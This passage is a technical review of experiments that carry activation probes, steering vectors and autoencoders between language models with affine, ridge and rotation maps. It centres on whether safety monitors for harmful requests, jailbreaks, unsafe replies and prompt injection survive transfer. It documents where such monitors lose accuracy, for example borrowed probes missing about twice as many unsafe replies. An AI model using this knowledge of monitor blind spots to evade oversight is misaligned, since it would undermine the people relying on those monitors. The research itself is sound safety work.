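Chen and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests on a single group of maps. For each pair of models they trained two affine maps together, one "up" from the smaller model to the larger and one "down". If s and l are the two models' activations for the same token, the training loss is

‖up(s) − l‖² + ‖down(l) − s‖² + α‖down(up(s)) − s‖² + α‖up(down(l)) − l‖²

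with each term averaged over the entries of the vector. The first two terms reward accurate translation, and the last two reward maps that undo each other. They set α to 1 and trained on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and picked the larger model's layer by its SVCCA score with that one, which is a sensible use for a similarity score.

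To test the maps, they ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activations, and ran the result through the later layers of the other model. The table gives the resulting next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
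| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues say that the weaker model limits the combined one. This fits the GPT-2 pair, where the small model's early layers followed by the medium model's later layers did almost as well as the small model alone. It doesn't fully explain the other two pairs, where the same arrangement did clearly worse than either model alone. For Gemma, the combined model's loss was 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so the probability it assigned to the correct next token was typically 2.5 times lower.

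Because the maps are affine, they can also transfer a whole sparse autoencoder to the larger model. The down map transfers the encoder, as it does a probe, and the up map transfers the decoder, as it does a steering vector. The transferred autoencoders left 39 to 52 percent of the larger models' variance unexplained, compared with 11 to 21 percent for the originals on their own models. They were poor without further training, but starting from one saved 30 to 50 percent of the compute needed to reach about 90 percent explained variance. Fitting the maps took about 1 percent of the compute of a full training run.

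Probes transferred better than autoencoders. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on the raw activations of Pythia 70M and transferred to the 160M model was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model directly. Without refitting, the probes on autoencoder features described earlier did badly mainly on datasets about identifying programming or human languages, and refitting restored their accuracy there too.

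### Languages that transfer and languages that don't

The steering results show most clearly what an affine map can lose. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted Gemma's average activation on English text from its average on text in that language. They used the difference to try to make the model answer English prompts in that language. The table shows the percentage of 163 prompts on which this worked for some of the languages.

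| Language | 9B, own vector | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| French | 9 | 83 | 77 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 69 | 48 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 85 | 48 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Latvian | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 20 vectors mapped from 9B to 2B, six kept more than 80 percent of the native vector's effect and nine kept less than 20 percent. Czech is the clearest failure, because each model's own Czech vector worked about half the time but the map transferred neither.

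Transfer was better for languages more common in OpenWebText, which makes sense given the training loss. Czech text makes up a tiny share of a mostly English collection, so a map can get the Czech direction completely wrong with little increase in its average error. Step 3 of the argument fails here even though the maps fit well overall and both models have the feature.

The 9B model's native vectors failed for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, yet vectors mapped from the 2B model succeeded more than half the time for all four. When the languages are sorted by language code, the native vectors worked less than 10 percent of the time for nine in a row, from French to Romanian. A fault in the experiment with the native 9B vectors seems more likely than a real inability to steer the model into French. The comparison from 9B to 2B doesn't have this problem.

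Vectors for following instructions, such as formatting requests, also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. They computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, where such tokens precede the model's reply, but trained their maps on text that had none. Many monitors read activations at the same position, so anchor texts for a monitor should probably use the chat format used in deployment.

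How well the maps carried a feature also depended on its type. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. They called an autoencoder feature structural if it was active on all versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. One structural feature, for example, represented the last comma in a list. Between the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Most monitors are meant to detect semantic properties, so a good average over many features is weak evidence that any particular one transferred well.

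### Reading an activation and running a model on it

A linear probe reads a mapped activation along one direction, so errors orthogonal to that direction don't affect its output. The receiving model's remaining layers use many directions at once, and errors in one layer carry into the next. A map can therefore be accurate enough for a probe but too inaccurate for the remaining layers to produce useful output.

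Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested the second. They trained a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's, two thirds of the way through each model. After scaling to equal length, the mapped activations had an average cosine of 0.97 with the larger model's real activations. They gave both models 396 questions that require combining facts from a passage, and inserted the smaller model's mapped activations into the larger model.

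| Inserted into Pythia-410M | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| Mapped activations, added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations as a replacement | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from the wrong question | 0.6% |

Adding the mapped activations made no reliable difference, and replacing the larger model's own activations with them destroyed its answers. Part of the reason is that a cosine similarity of 0.97 still leaves an angle of about 13 degrees, which makes the error 23 percent as long as the activation itself. Zhang and Xin also trained the map to match direction but not length, and the mapped activations came out about 80 times too short, although correcting this barely helped.

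In the control, the right question's activations did hardly any better than the wrong question's. This suggests that mapped activations don't carry information about individual questions, although the paper interprets the control as a sign that they do.

The failure to improve on 8.8 percent is weak evidence against the map, because the larger model had already read the passage and the smaller model had little to add. Passing on the smaller model's notes as text didn't help either. The harm from replacing activations is more informative, but it may have a specific cause. In a pilot reported in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that replacing the activation at the first token position wrecked all further generation, because the attention layers depend on an unusually large activation there. Zhang and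 Xin seem to have replaced the activations for the whole prompt, which would include that position. Chen and colleagues had much milder losses when they joined two other Pythia models, so running a model on mapped activations isn't hopeless even in this family.

Cárdenas Piepereit trained small neural networks to map middle-layer activations between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which come from three different developers. In a test on 20 held-out questions, the real activation closest to the mapped one came from the same question 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. CKA between these models' middle layers was only 0.16 to 0.42, so a low score did not rule out a useful map. Mapping from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance. FLAN-T5 has a different architecture, and its CKA with Qwen2 was about 0.01.

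He then inserted each mapped activation into the receiving model at the end of a blank prompt and had the model generate text. A trial succeeded if the text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. Mapping from Qwen2 to Phi-3 succeeded in 23 percent of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the activation for a different question. Mapping into Mistral never succeeded, although those maps had matched questions just as well.

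The one positive result is fragile. The 30 trials came from ten questions with three random seeds each, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes, but the significance test treats the trials as independent. The text was also only loosely related to the question. For example, an activation for the square of 9 led to a calculation of a triangle's area. The gap between matching and generation for Mistral is a more solid finding, and it agrees with the Pythia result that a good fit doesn't guarantee a usable state.

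### Late layers and middle layers

Gorbett and Jana report that a linear map between independently trained models works only in the last one or two layers. Most monitors use activations from middle layers, so this result seems to rule out most probe transfer.

One study fitted affine maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 1.55 million pairs of tokens. It decoded the mapped activations with the receiving model's output head, the final matrix that turns an activation into scores for the next token. When activations from Qwen's last layer were mapped to Llama and decoded with Llama's head, 70 percent of answers to 100 multiple-choice questions were correct, the same as for Qwen alone. Maps fitted a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the models gave 0 percent in both directions, and the output was fragments of rare words.

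The mapped activation probably produced poor text because it went straight to the output head, skipping the receiving model's remaining layers. An output head is built to take activations from the last layer. Llama's own activations from halfway through would probably also produce poor text if decoded this way, but the paper includes no such control. The experiment therefore shows that middle-layer activations are not yet in a form the output head can use, but it doesn't rule out a linear map between the two models' middle layers.

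The error of around 10⁻¹² that Gorbett and Jana report for every map probably measures how accurately the computer solved the regression equations, not how well the maps fit. They use this figure, which is as close to zero as a computer normally gets, to rule out a bad fit. But each output coordinate has only a few thousand adjustable values to match 1.55 million examples, so a perfect fit would be astonishing. Elsewhere in the paper, the error of a similar map on new text levels off at about 0.87.

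Their other findings have less bearing on probes than on decoding. Text quality depended strongly on how similarly the two models split text into tokens (a correlation of 0.90 across 23 pairs), as one would expect if an output head has to choose the next token from its own vocabulary. A probe that gives one score at the end of a prompt doesn't have to choose a token. Mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one also worked better than the reverse. When the source's layers do nearly all the computing, the answers can hardly be better than the source's own.

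Results differ when experiments read middle layers directly or run the remaining layers. Chen and colleagues joined the GPT-2 models near the middle and ran the rest of the larger model, and the combined model performed almost as well as the smaller one. Sadeghi and Becker tested probe transfer across three model families, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used neutral text to fit ridge maps between layers about 44 percent of the way through each model, then used the maps to transfer probes for true answers and for positive reviews. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model.

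Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and property. This is only a tendency, because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. One would expect this tendency if reading tolerates more error than intervening.

A linear map between the middle layers of independently trained models can therefore be good enough to transfer a probe for truth or sentiment. Both properties are common in ordinary text, as German is in web pages. A monitor for requests to write malware may be closer to the Czech case, and the overall fit of the map doesn't show which case applies.

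## Why a closer fit can transfer a probe worse

Maps that fitted well on average did not preserve the Czech steering vector. Alpman and Altun tested whether a closer fit improves transfer, and found that every map that fitted the anchor texts more closely than a rotation transferred probes less well than the rotation did. We would expect the opposite from step 3 of the argument, because if a map between two models preserves each feature's direction, a map that brings the activations closer together should preserve more of those directions.

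### Thirty pairs of models

The experiments used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two sizes of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model served as the source for the other five, giving 30 directed pairs. Each model received every prompt in its own chat format. The anchor texts were sentences from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, starting with 600 and increasing to 20,000.

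The probe has four core tasks. On hh-rlhf, it separates harmful requests from benign ones of similar length. On XSTest, it separates unsafe prompts from safe ones after training on a different benchmark, JailbreakBench. It also separates true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, and hard mathematics problems from easy ones on MATH-500.

The table gives the results with 20,000 anchors. Fit is measured on 1,000 held-out anchor sentences by the share of the source's variance that the map explains and by the cosine between mapped and real activations. The AUROCs are averages over the four tasks for the median pair.

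| Map | Variance explained | Cosine | AUROC, mean-shift probe | AUROC, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Rotation and one scale factor | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.870 | 0.835 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| Rotation plus a neural network | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.834 |
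| Neural network alone | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.849 | 0.816 |

Part of the difference in fit is due only to scale. A rotation can't shrink activations, and shrinking them reduces the squared error when the map's predictions are uncertain. Multiplying all the rotated activations by about 0.66 closes 42 percent of the gap in explained variance but doesn't change AUROC, because the scores stay in the same order. Scale doesn't explain the rest of that gap, or the gap in cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length.

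The loss in transfer is fairly small on average but uneven. With 600 anchors, ridge regression lowered the AUROC of mean-shift probes by 0.012 on hh-rlhf, 0.014 on MATH-500, 0.025 on XSTest and 0.060 on TruthfulQA. For logistic probes with 600 anchors, kernel ridge regression and the rotation tied at 0.820. Ridge's average also rose from 0.846 to 0.867 between two runs with 600 anchors, presumably because of how Alpman and Altun set the penalty. That change is as large as the final gap between ridge and the rotation. The result rules out the idea that a closer fit brings better transfer, but it isn't strong evidence that regression is a bad way to transfer a probe.

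The thirty pairs are also weaker evidence than thirty independent pairs would be, because they come from only six models and one unusual model affects ten pairs. To allow for this, Alpman and Altun resampled source and target models separately, and the rotation's average advantage over each of the other maps at 600 anchors stayed above zero. But resampling six models can't show how a seventh would behave. One research group ran all of these experiments, on test sets of 108 to 450 prompts.

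### How regression weakens a probe

Suppose two models have identical activations, so the correct map changes nothing. If λ is the ridge penalty per anchor text, ridge regression multiplies a direction of variance v by

v / (v + λ)

With λ = 10, it keeps 10/20 = 0.5 of a direction with variance 10 but only 1/11 ≈ 0.09 of a direction with variance 1.

A source probe might have a weight of 0.2 on the strong direction and 1 on the weak one. Before mapping, the strong direction typically moves the score by 0.2 × √10 = 0.63 and the weak direction moves it by 1, about 1.6 times as much. After mapping, they move it by 0.32 and 0.09, so the weak direction contributes 0.29 times as much as the strong one. If the weak direction holds the property as +1 or −1 and the strong one holds unrelated Gaussian variation, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.66.

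In that example, ridge regression also fits worse than the rotation, which fits perfectly. We need to add noise to get a map that fits better but transfers worse. Suppose the target holds the same two values as the source, each with independent noise of variance 1 added. The best rotation still leaves the values unchanged and explains 82 percent of the source's variance. The best regression multiplies the strong direction by 10/11 and the weak one by 1/2, and explains 87 percent. The same probe has an AUROC of 0.88 with the rotation and 0.82 with the regression.

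Half of the target's variance along the weak direction is noise, so halving the target's activation along that direction gives the best estimate of the source's activation. But a monitor's accuracy depends on how clearly the property stands out from everything else that affects its score, and the regression shrinks the property's signal more than the rest.

The variance of real activations is uneven enough for this to happen. Alpman and Altun ranked the directions of the anchor activations by variance and found 97.3 percent of the variance in the top quarter. Ridge regression kept 88 percent of the size of directions in that quarter and 12 percent in the bottom quarter, a ratio of 7.1. Yet native probes had 19.6 percent of their squared weight outside the top quarter on TruthfulQA and 39.6 percent on MATH-500. A map can therefore damage a good part of a probe while barely reducing the fit.

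Shrinkage is probably part of the explanation, but I think three details in the same results show that it can't be all of it. If it were the only cause, ridge regression should harm transfer most on MATH-500, whose probes rely most on the weaker directions, but the harm was about four times as large on TruthfulQA.

Shrinkage also doesn't easily explain the whitening result. A whitened rotation scales the target's weak directions up instead of down, yet it also fitted 600 anchors better than a plain rotation (a cosine of 0.68 against 0.60) and transferred worse (0.85 against 0.88). A simpler explanation for both maps is that a plain rotation preserves the relative sizes of directions, and changing those sizes either way can hurt transfer.

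The third detail concerns the explanation's main measurement, the cosine between a carried mean-shift probe and the target's own mean-shift probe. With 20,000 anchors, this cosine averaged 0.43 for the rotation and 0.07 to 0.14 for the other maps. Alpman and Altun take the lower cosines as a sign that the other maps distort the probe. But ridge regression multiplies the carried weights by an inverse covariance, which tilts them away from the mean-shift direction, and a tilted probe can be excellent. When the number of anchors rose from 600 to 20,000, ridge's cosine fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while its transfer improved. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 but cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with their own model's mean-shift direction.

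### Where regression does as well or better

Sadeghi and Becker compared the same two maps on other models and got a different ranking. With 12,800 neutral texts as anchors, the rotation and ridge regression transferred probes about equally well in 10 of 12 cases. The other two cases transferred sentiment probes into Gemma 3, where the rotation kept 57 and 76 percent of the above-chance AUROC and ridge regression kept 86 and 91 percent. Gemma 3's activations at that layer are about 1,000 times as long as Qwen's and 4,000 times as long as Llama's, and its mean-shift direction has a large component unrelated to sentiment. A few oversized directions may explain the difference, because ridge regression, unlike a rotation, can rescale them individually.

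Regression also outperforms rotation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026), which is about steering. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's activation space that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted maps between two models' directions for 6,000 words, used the maps to carry over the directions for 300 other words, and checked whether these changed the target model's predictions in the same way as its own directions did. In the middle layers, the rank correlation was 0.78 for a rotation and 0.85 for ridge regression. A rotation with the axes rescaled before and after it reached 0.84, so nearly all of ridge's gain came from rescaling.

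The difference may come from the data used to fit the map. Murphy and Brostow fitted theirs on the kind of vector they later used it to transfer, so a smaller error on the anchors meant a smaller error on those vectors. A monitor's map is usually fitted on neutral text, where the monitored property hardly varies, so preserving that property does little to reduce the regression's error.

An experiment by Alpman and Altun supports this reading. They used ridge regression to predict the source probe's scores directly from the target's activations on the anchors, without the map. With 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors, this did worse than the rotation by 0.034 AUROC. The gap was 0.013 with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text, and the two methods tied with unlabeled texts resembling each task's own inputs. The rotation's advantage therefore seems largest when the anchors carry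 little information about the property.

Better anchors also helped the rotation. The mixed set made no difference on the four core tasks, but it helped when a probe for prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) was trained on one dataset and tested on another, deepset. AUROC on that test rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for mean-shift probes and from 0.84 to 0.94 for logistic probes. These 600 mixed texts worked better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences. Dialogue alone and non-English text alone each gave about the same gain for mean-shift probes, while code alone gave almost none. One reason to mix text types is that dialogue alone lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.028.

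Anchor texts resembling the task raised the four-task average from 0.88 to 0.90. Most of that gain came from TruthfulQA, where the anchors also used the same question-and-answer template as the test, so the shared format may explain part of it.

### From covariance-inverted to mean-shift probes

The choice of probe mattered more than the choice of map. Alpman and Altun compared a continuous family of probes, which depends on Σ, the covariance of the activations within each class. It records how much activations vary along each direction for reasons other than the label. The family is

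Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ + γ(tr(Σ)/d)I

w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where tr(Σ)/d is the average variance per dimension and I is the identity matrix. At γ = 1 the covariance drops out and w is the mean-shift probe. As γ approaches 0, the formula divides by the full covariance, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance gets a hundred times the weight for the same difference between the classes.

In the two-dimensional toy model, truth moves an activation along (1, 0) and topic moves it along (2, 2). Here w(γ) points along (1, −(1 − γ)). At γ = 1, this is the mean-shift direction, which has an AUROC of 0.75. At γ = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.875. As γ approaches 0, w(γ) approaches (1, −1), the direction that logistic regression found, which has an AUROC of 1.0.

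Some covariance inversion can therefore help a probe on its own model. Alpman and Altun used a rotation to transfer such probes to other models, and the table shows the results for the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. Each cell gives the transferred AUROC before the slash and the native AUROC after it. The last column gives the transferred AUROC of a logistic probe with its regularization tuned on the source.

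| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 (mean-shift) | Tuned logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.940 / 0.965 | 0.964 / 0.974 | 0.973 / 0.980 | 0.978 / 0.980 | 0.978 |
| XSTest | 0.866 / 0.916 | 0.898 / 0.937 | 0.930 / 0.957 | 0.970 / 0.976 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 / 0.853 | 0.739 / 0.929 | 0.813 / 0.931 | 0.824 / 0.873 | 0.802 |
| MATH-500 | 0.608 / 0.736 | 0.614 / 0.750 | 0.669 / 0.778 | 0.776 / 0.787 | 0.705 |

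Transfer improves on every task all the way to the mean-shift end (γ = 1). Above-chance retention rises from 28 to 86 percent on TruthfulQA and from 48 to 95 percent on MATH-500. On TruthfulQA, however, going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 1 lowers the native AUROC from 0.931 to 0.873 while slightly raising the transferred AUROC, so γ = 0.9 is the better choice for a probe used on the old model and γ = 1 for one that will be transferred.

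The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo gave similar results, with mean-shift probes keeping 87 to 99 percent of native above-chance performance. Over all 30 pairs, mean-shift probes beat tuned logistic ones by 0.054 on average. When sources and targets are resampled, this advantage is clearly above zero only on XSTest and MATH-500.

One exception is deepset, where logistic probes transferred better than mean-shift probes by about 0.05, whichever anchors Alpman and Altun used. Transfer also depends on the layer. For the same 12 pairs, the transferred mean-shift AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.824 at 60 percent of the way through the models but 0.667 at the halfway point, where retention was 59 percent.

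Some models also have a poor mean-shift probe even before transfer. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma 3's probe reached an AUROC of only 0.60 for true answers and 0.63 for positive reviews on Gemma 3 itself, and 0.52 to 0.58 after they transferred it to Llama or Qwen. Alpman and Altun did not have this problem with their Gemma 4 models. This failure is easy to detect because it appears on the source model, where labels are available.

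### Why tuning on the source model misleads

On balanced, centered data, a very strong penalty on large weights turns a logistic probe into the mean-shift probe, while a weak penalty lets it use low-variance directions. Practitioners usually choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation: they train on part of the labeled data with each setting, test on the rest, and keep the setting that scores best. On the source model, this tends to select a penalty that is too weak for the probe to transfer well. The tuned probes had cosines of 0.34 to 0.52 with the mean-shift direction.

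Alpman and Altun expected more training data to fix the problem, since a larger sample should give a better estimate of the covariance. They predicted in advance that the advantage of mean-shift probes would shrink as the source's training set grew from 50 examples to all available examples. The advantage didn't shrink reliably on any of the four tasks, and on XSTest it grew from 0.034 to 0.064.

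Two follow-up experiments suggest different explanations. One, on TruthfulQA, held γ at 0.1 and increased the training set from 30 examples to 300. The native AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but the transferred AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra data helped the probe find directions that were useful in the source model but useless or harmful elsewhere.

Even when tested on the model they were trained on, logistic probes got worse on XSTest as the JailbreakBench training set grew from 50 prompts to 200. This happened for all six models, with the average AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.96, while mean-shift probes stayed flat. Cross-validation on JailbreakBench chose settings that suited that dataset. So at least some of the mean-shift probe's advantage on XSTest comes from generalizing better to a new dataset rather than to a new model.

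### Which directions two models share

Low-variance directions are unreliable because they match poorly between models. Alpman and Altun found the principal directions of the source's within-class variation, then measured how well the values along each one correlated with those along the corresponding direction in the target on test prompts. Directions with more variance tended to match better in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. The rank correlation between variance and match was typically between 0.44 and 0.59 for the first 12 pairs.

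Some of this may be due more to the Procrustes map than to the models. The map's formula gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so it would align them best even if the models shared all directions equally well.

Low-variance directions are also hard to estimate within a single model. Alpman and Altun split each training set in half and trained a probe on each half. The two probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18 at γ = 0.3, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 at γ = 1. A covariance-inverted probe therefore depends heavily on which examples were in its training set, and much of its weight vector is noise even before transfer.

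After correcting for this noise and for what 600 anchors can't cover, some mismatch remained. On a scale where 1 means that the two models' mean-shift directions agree perfectly, agreement was 0.63 on hh-rlhf, 0.51 on XSTest, 0.37 on TruthfulQA and 0.21 on MATH-500. Moving toward the mean-shift end reduced the mismatch on TruthfulQA in both sets of pairs. On hh-rlhf it reduced the mismatch in the first 12 pairs but increased it in the other 18. Mean-shift probes transfer best on all four tasks, but apparently not for the same reason on every task.

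The results did not support Alpman and Altun's first hypothesis, that logistic probes lose accuracy because part of their weight lies outside the main directions of the anchor activations. If it were right, probes with more weight inside those directions would transfer better, but the correlation between the two was only 0.01. Removing the weight outside those directions raised the AUROC by 0.066 on TruthfulQA but lowered it by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on MATH-500. This is another reason not to assume that the main directions of neutral text are the ones that matter.

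If the mismatch differs from one source model to the next, averaging probes from several sources should cancel some of it. Alpman and Altun transferred mean-shift probes to each target from every model outside its family, scaled them to equal length and averaged them. Compared with a typical single source, the average gained 0.006 on XSTest, 0.012 on MATH-500 and 0.018 on TruthfulQA. They report that this closed 38 to 46 percent of the gap to a native probe, excluding targets where a single source already matched or beat the native probe. They chose this exclusion after seeing the results, so the raw gains are the safer figures. Adding a second source family helped more than adding a third.

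Averaging requires probes for the same property on several source models. Anyone who still has the labeled texts used to train those probes could train one on the target model instead, so averaging is mainly useful to someone who kept the old probes but lost the training data.

### Directions that disagree and still work

On MATH-500, the carried and native mean-shift probes have a cosine of about 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees, yet the carried probe keeps about 95 percent of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. This suggests that a probe can detect a feature without pointing closely along the feature's direction.

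A probe's AUROC depends on the distance between the classes along its direction relative to the spread within each class. Its angle to the native probe affects this only indirectly. Suppose the classes in the target lie 2 apart along the first axis, with a standard deviation of 1, and activations hardly vary along the second axis, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The native probe (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92. A carried probe (0.13, 0.99) puts most of its weight on the second axis. The gap between the classes along its direction is only 0.26, but the spread is only 0.14, so its AUROC is 0.91. It keeps 97 percent of the native probe's above-chance performance, even though the cosine between the two probes is 0.13.

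The same thing can occur when several directions carry information about the label, because two probes can then rely on different ones. This seems likely for MATH-500, since hard and easy mathematics problems probably differ in topic, wording and notation. It would be a more worrying explanation, because probes that use different cues may disagree on new inputs. With 108 test problems and a native AUROC of only 0.79, there isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

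Sadeghi and Becker transferred the mean-shift directions for sentiment from Llama and Qwen into Gemma 3. The transferred directions had cosines of −0.02 and −0.17 with Gemma's own mean-shift direction, no better than a direction computed from shuffled labels, but they steered Gemma about 70 percent as strongly as its own direction did. Sadeghi and Becker suspect that most of the length of Gemma's own direction is unrelated to sentiment.

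Neither a low cosine nor a good fit on the anchors therefore shows whether a probe has transferred. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 13 to 47 percent of the variance on the texts used to test the probes, yet the probes transferred well. Conversely, Zhou and colleagues' affine and neural maps had lower error but matched translations worse. To find out whether a probe works on the target model, one has to test it there on labeled examples.

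### Reading and steering across models

The mean-shift direction is also the usual choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker used the same family of probes to test whether the best direction for reading a property is also the best one for changing it. They write the setting as λ, with γ = λ/(λ + τ), where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. Setting λ = τ therefore gives γ = 0.5.

Pushing a model harder along a direction changes more of its behavior, whether or not the change is wanted. For a fair comparison, the strength of each direction was adjusted until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. The experiment then measured how far each direction moved the model toward true answers or positive words.

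In each of the three models, probes worked best near λ = τ, while steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean-shift end. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean-shift direction's steering effect. Across ten layers per model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean-shift end as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

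Mean-shift vectors carried from one model to another had 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the target model's own vectors, while carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of above-chance AUROC. These percentages measure different things, and AUROC understates the loss for a probe near its ceiling. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85 percent of its above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation directly, probes kept 65 to 79 percent of it. By that measure, probes kept a larger share than steering vectors did in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 12 by AUROC. All 12 cases come from three models, so they are not 12 independent tests.

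The method used to transfer a direction between models can matter more than the choice of direction. When Sadeghi and Becker deliberately transferred probes into Gemma 3 using the steering law, the probes kept between −10 and 17 percent of their above-chance AUROC. The same probes kept 86 to 91 percent when transferred using the probe law.

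## When the property is readable but the borrowed probe fails

Step 4 of the argument is that a probe carried into the target's coordinates detects the same property there. This step can fail for three reasons, each with its own test: the target doesn't represent the property, the carried probe points in the wrong direction, or the label means something different for the target.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
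|---|---|---|
| The target lacks the information | Retrain a probe on the target | The retrained probe does badly too |
| The carried probe misses the target's direction | Compare the carried probe with the retrained one | The retrained probe works and the labels agree, but the two probes rank inputs differently |
| The label differs between models | Label the same inputs separately for each model | The two sets of labels often disagree |

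Retraining the probe tests only for the first cause. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, a retrained probe doesn't measure transfer, even if it scores perfectly. A low score isn't conclusive either, since the probe may have been trained on too few labels or on the wrong layer.

Comparing two probes' scores on the same inputs is more informative than comparing their directions, because probes can work almost equally well at a wide angle to each other, as they did on MATH-500. Using few anchors also widens the angle. Alpman and Altun estimated that with 600 anchor texts, the cosine between carried and native mean-shift directions could reach at most 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the task.

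### Angles to anchors across all layers

Bakker and Louizos tested borrowed probes on several kinds of label, so their results help to tell the three causes apart. In their relative representations, they measure similarity to each anchor text by the angle in radians,

arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

and compute it over all layers at once. For each input, they join the activations from every layer into one long vector, which for Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. They then measure its angle to the matching vector for each anchor. The probe sees only these 300 or 600 angles, so nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. The anchors come from the training data of the task itself.

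The trivia tests use multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and SciQ, with two or four options. One probe predicts the option the model is about to choose, and another predicts the correct option. For the safety tests, each model replied to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled the replies safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts this label from the activations over the reply. For mathematics, the probe uses the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

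The trivia and safety tests used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B, two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3-4B. Several of them solved too few mathematics problems to train a correctness probe, so the mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model was the target in turn.

The table gives AUROCs. "Average source" is the mean over all the other models' probes. "Calibrated source" is the probe that did best on the remaining source models, chosen without labels from the target.

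| Task | Native, raw activations | Native, angles | Average source | Calibrated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct of two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| TruthfulQA, correct of four | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.769 |
| MMLU, correct of two | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, correct of two | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails, unsafe reply | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
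| Toxic-chat, unsafe reply | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500, correct solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

A native probe performs nearly as well on angles as on raw activations, and better on mathematics. Calibrated probes keep 99 percent of the native probe's above-chance AUROC for the chosen option, 91 percent for the correct option, 85 percent for safety and 88 percent for mathematics.

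But calibration requires labeled data from several source models, and a company replacing its only monitored model has just one. For that company, the average source's retention is a better guide, at about 98, 89, 76 and 79 percent. AUROC also understates the loss at a strict threshold. When probes were allowed to flag 10 percent of safe BeaverTails replies, native probes caught 82 percent of the unsafe replies and calibrated borrowed probes caught 64 percent, so the borrowed probes missed about twice as many.

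### Raw probes between two models of the same shape

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a raw probe from one can score the other's activations directly. Bakker and Louizos used this pair as a control. Raw probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480 on trivia and 0.497 on safety. When the probes used angles to anchors instead, the trivia average rose to 0.940, so matching dimensions can't explain the successful transfer.

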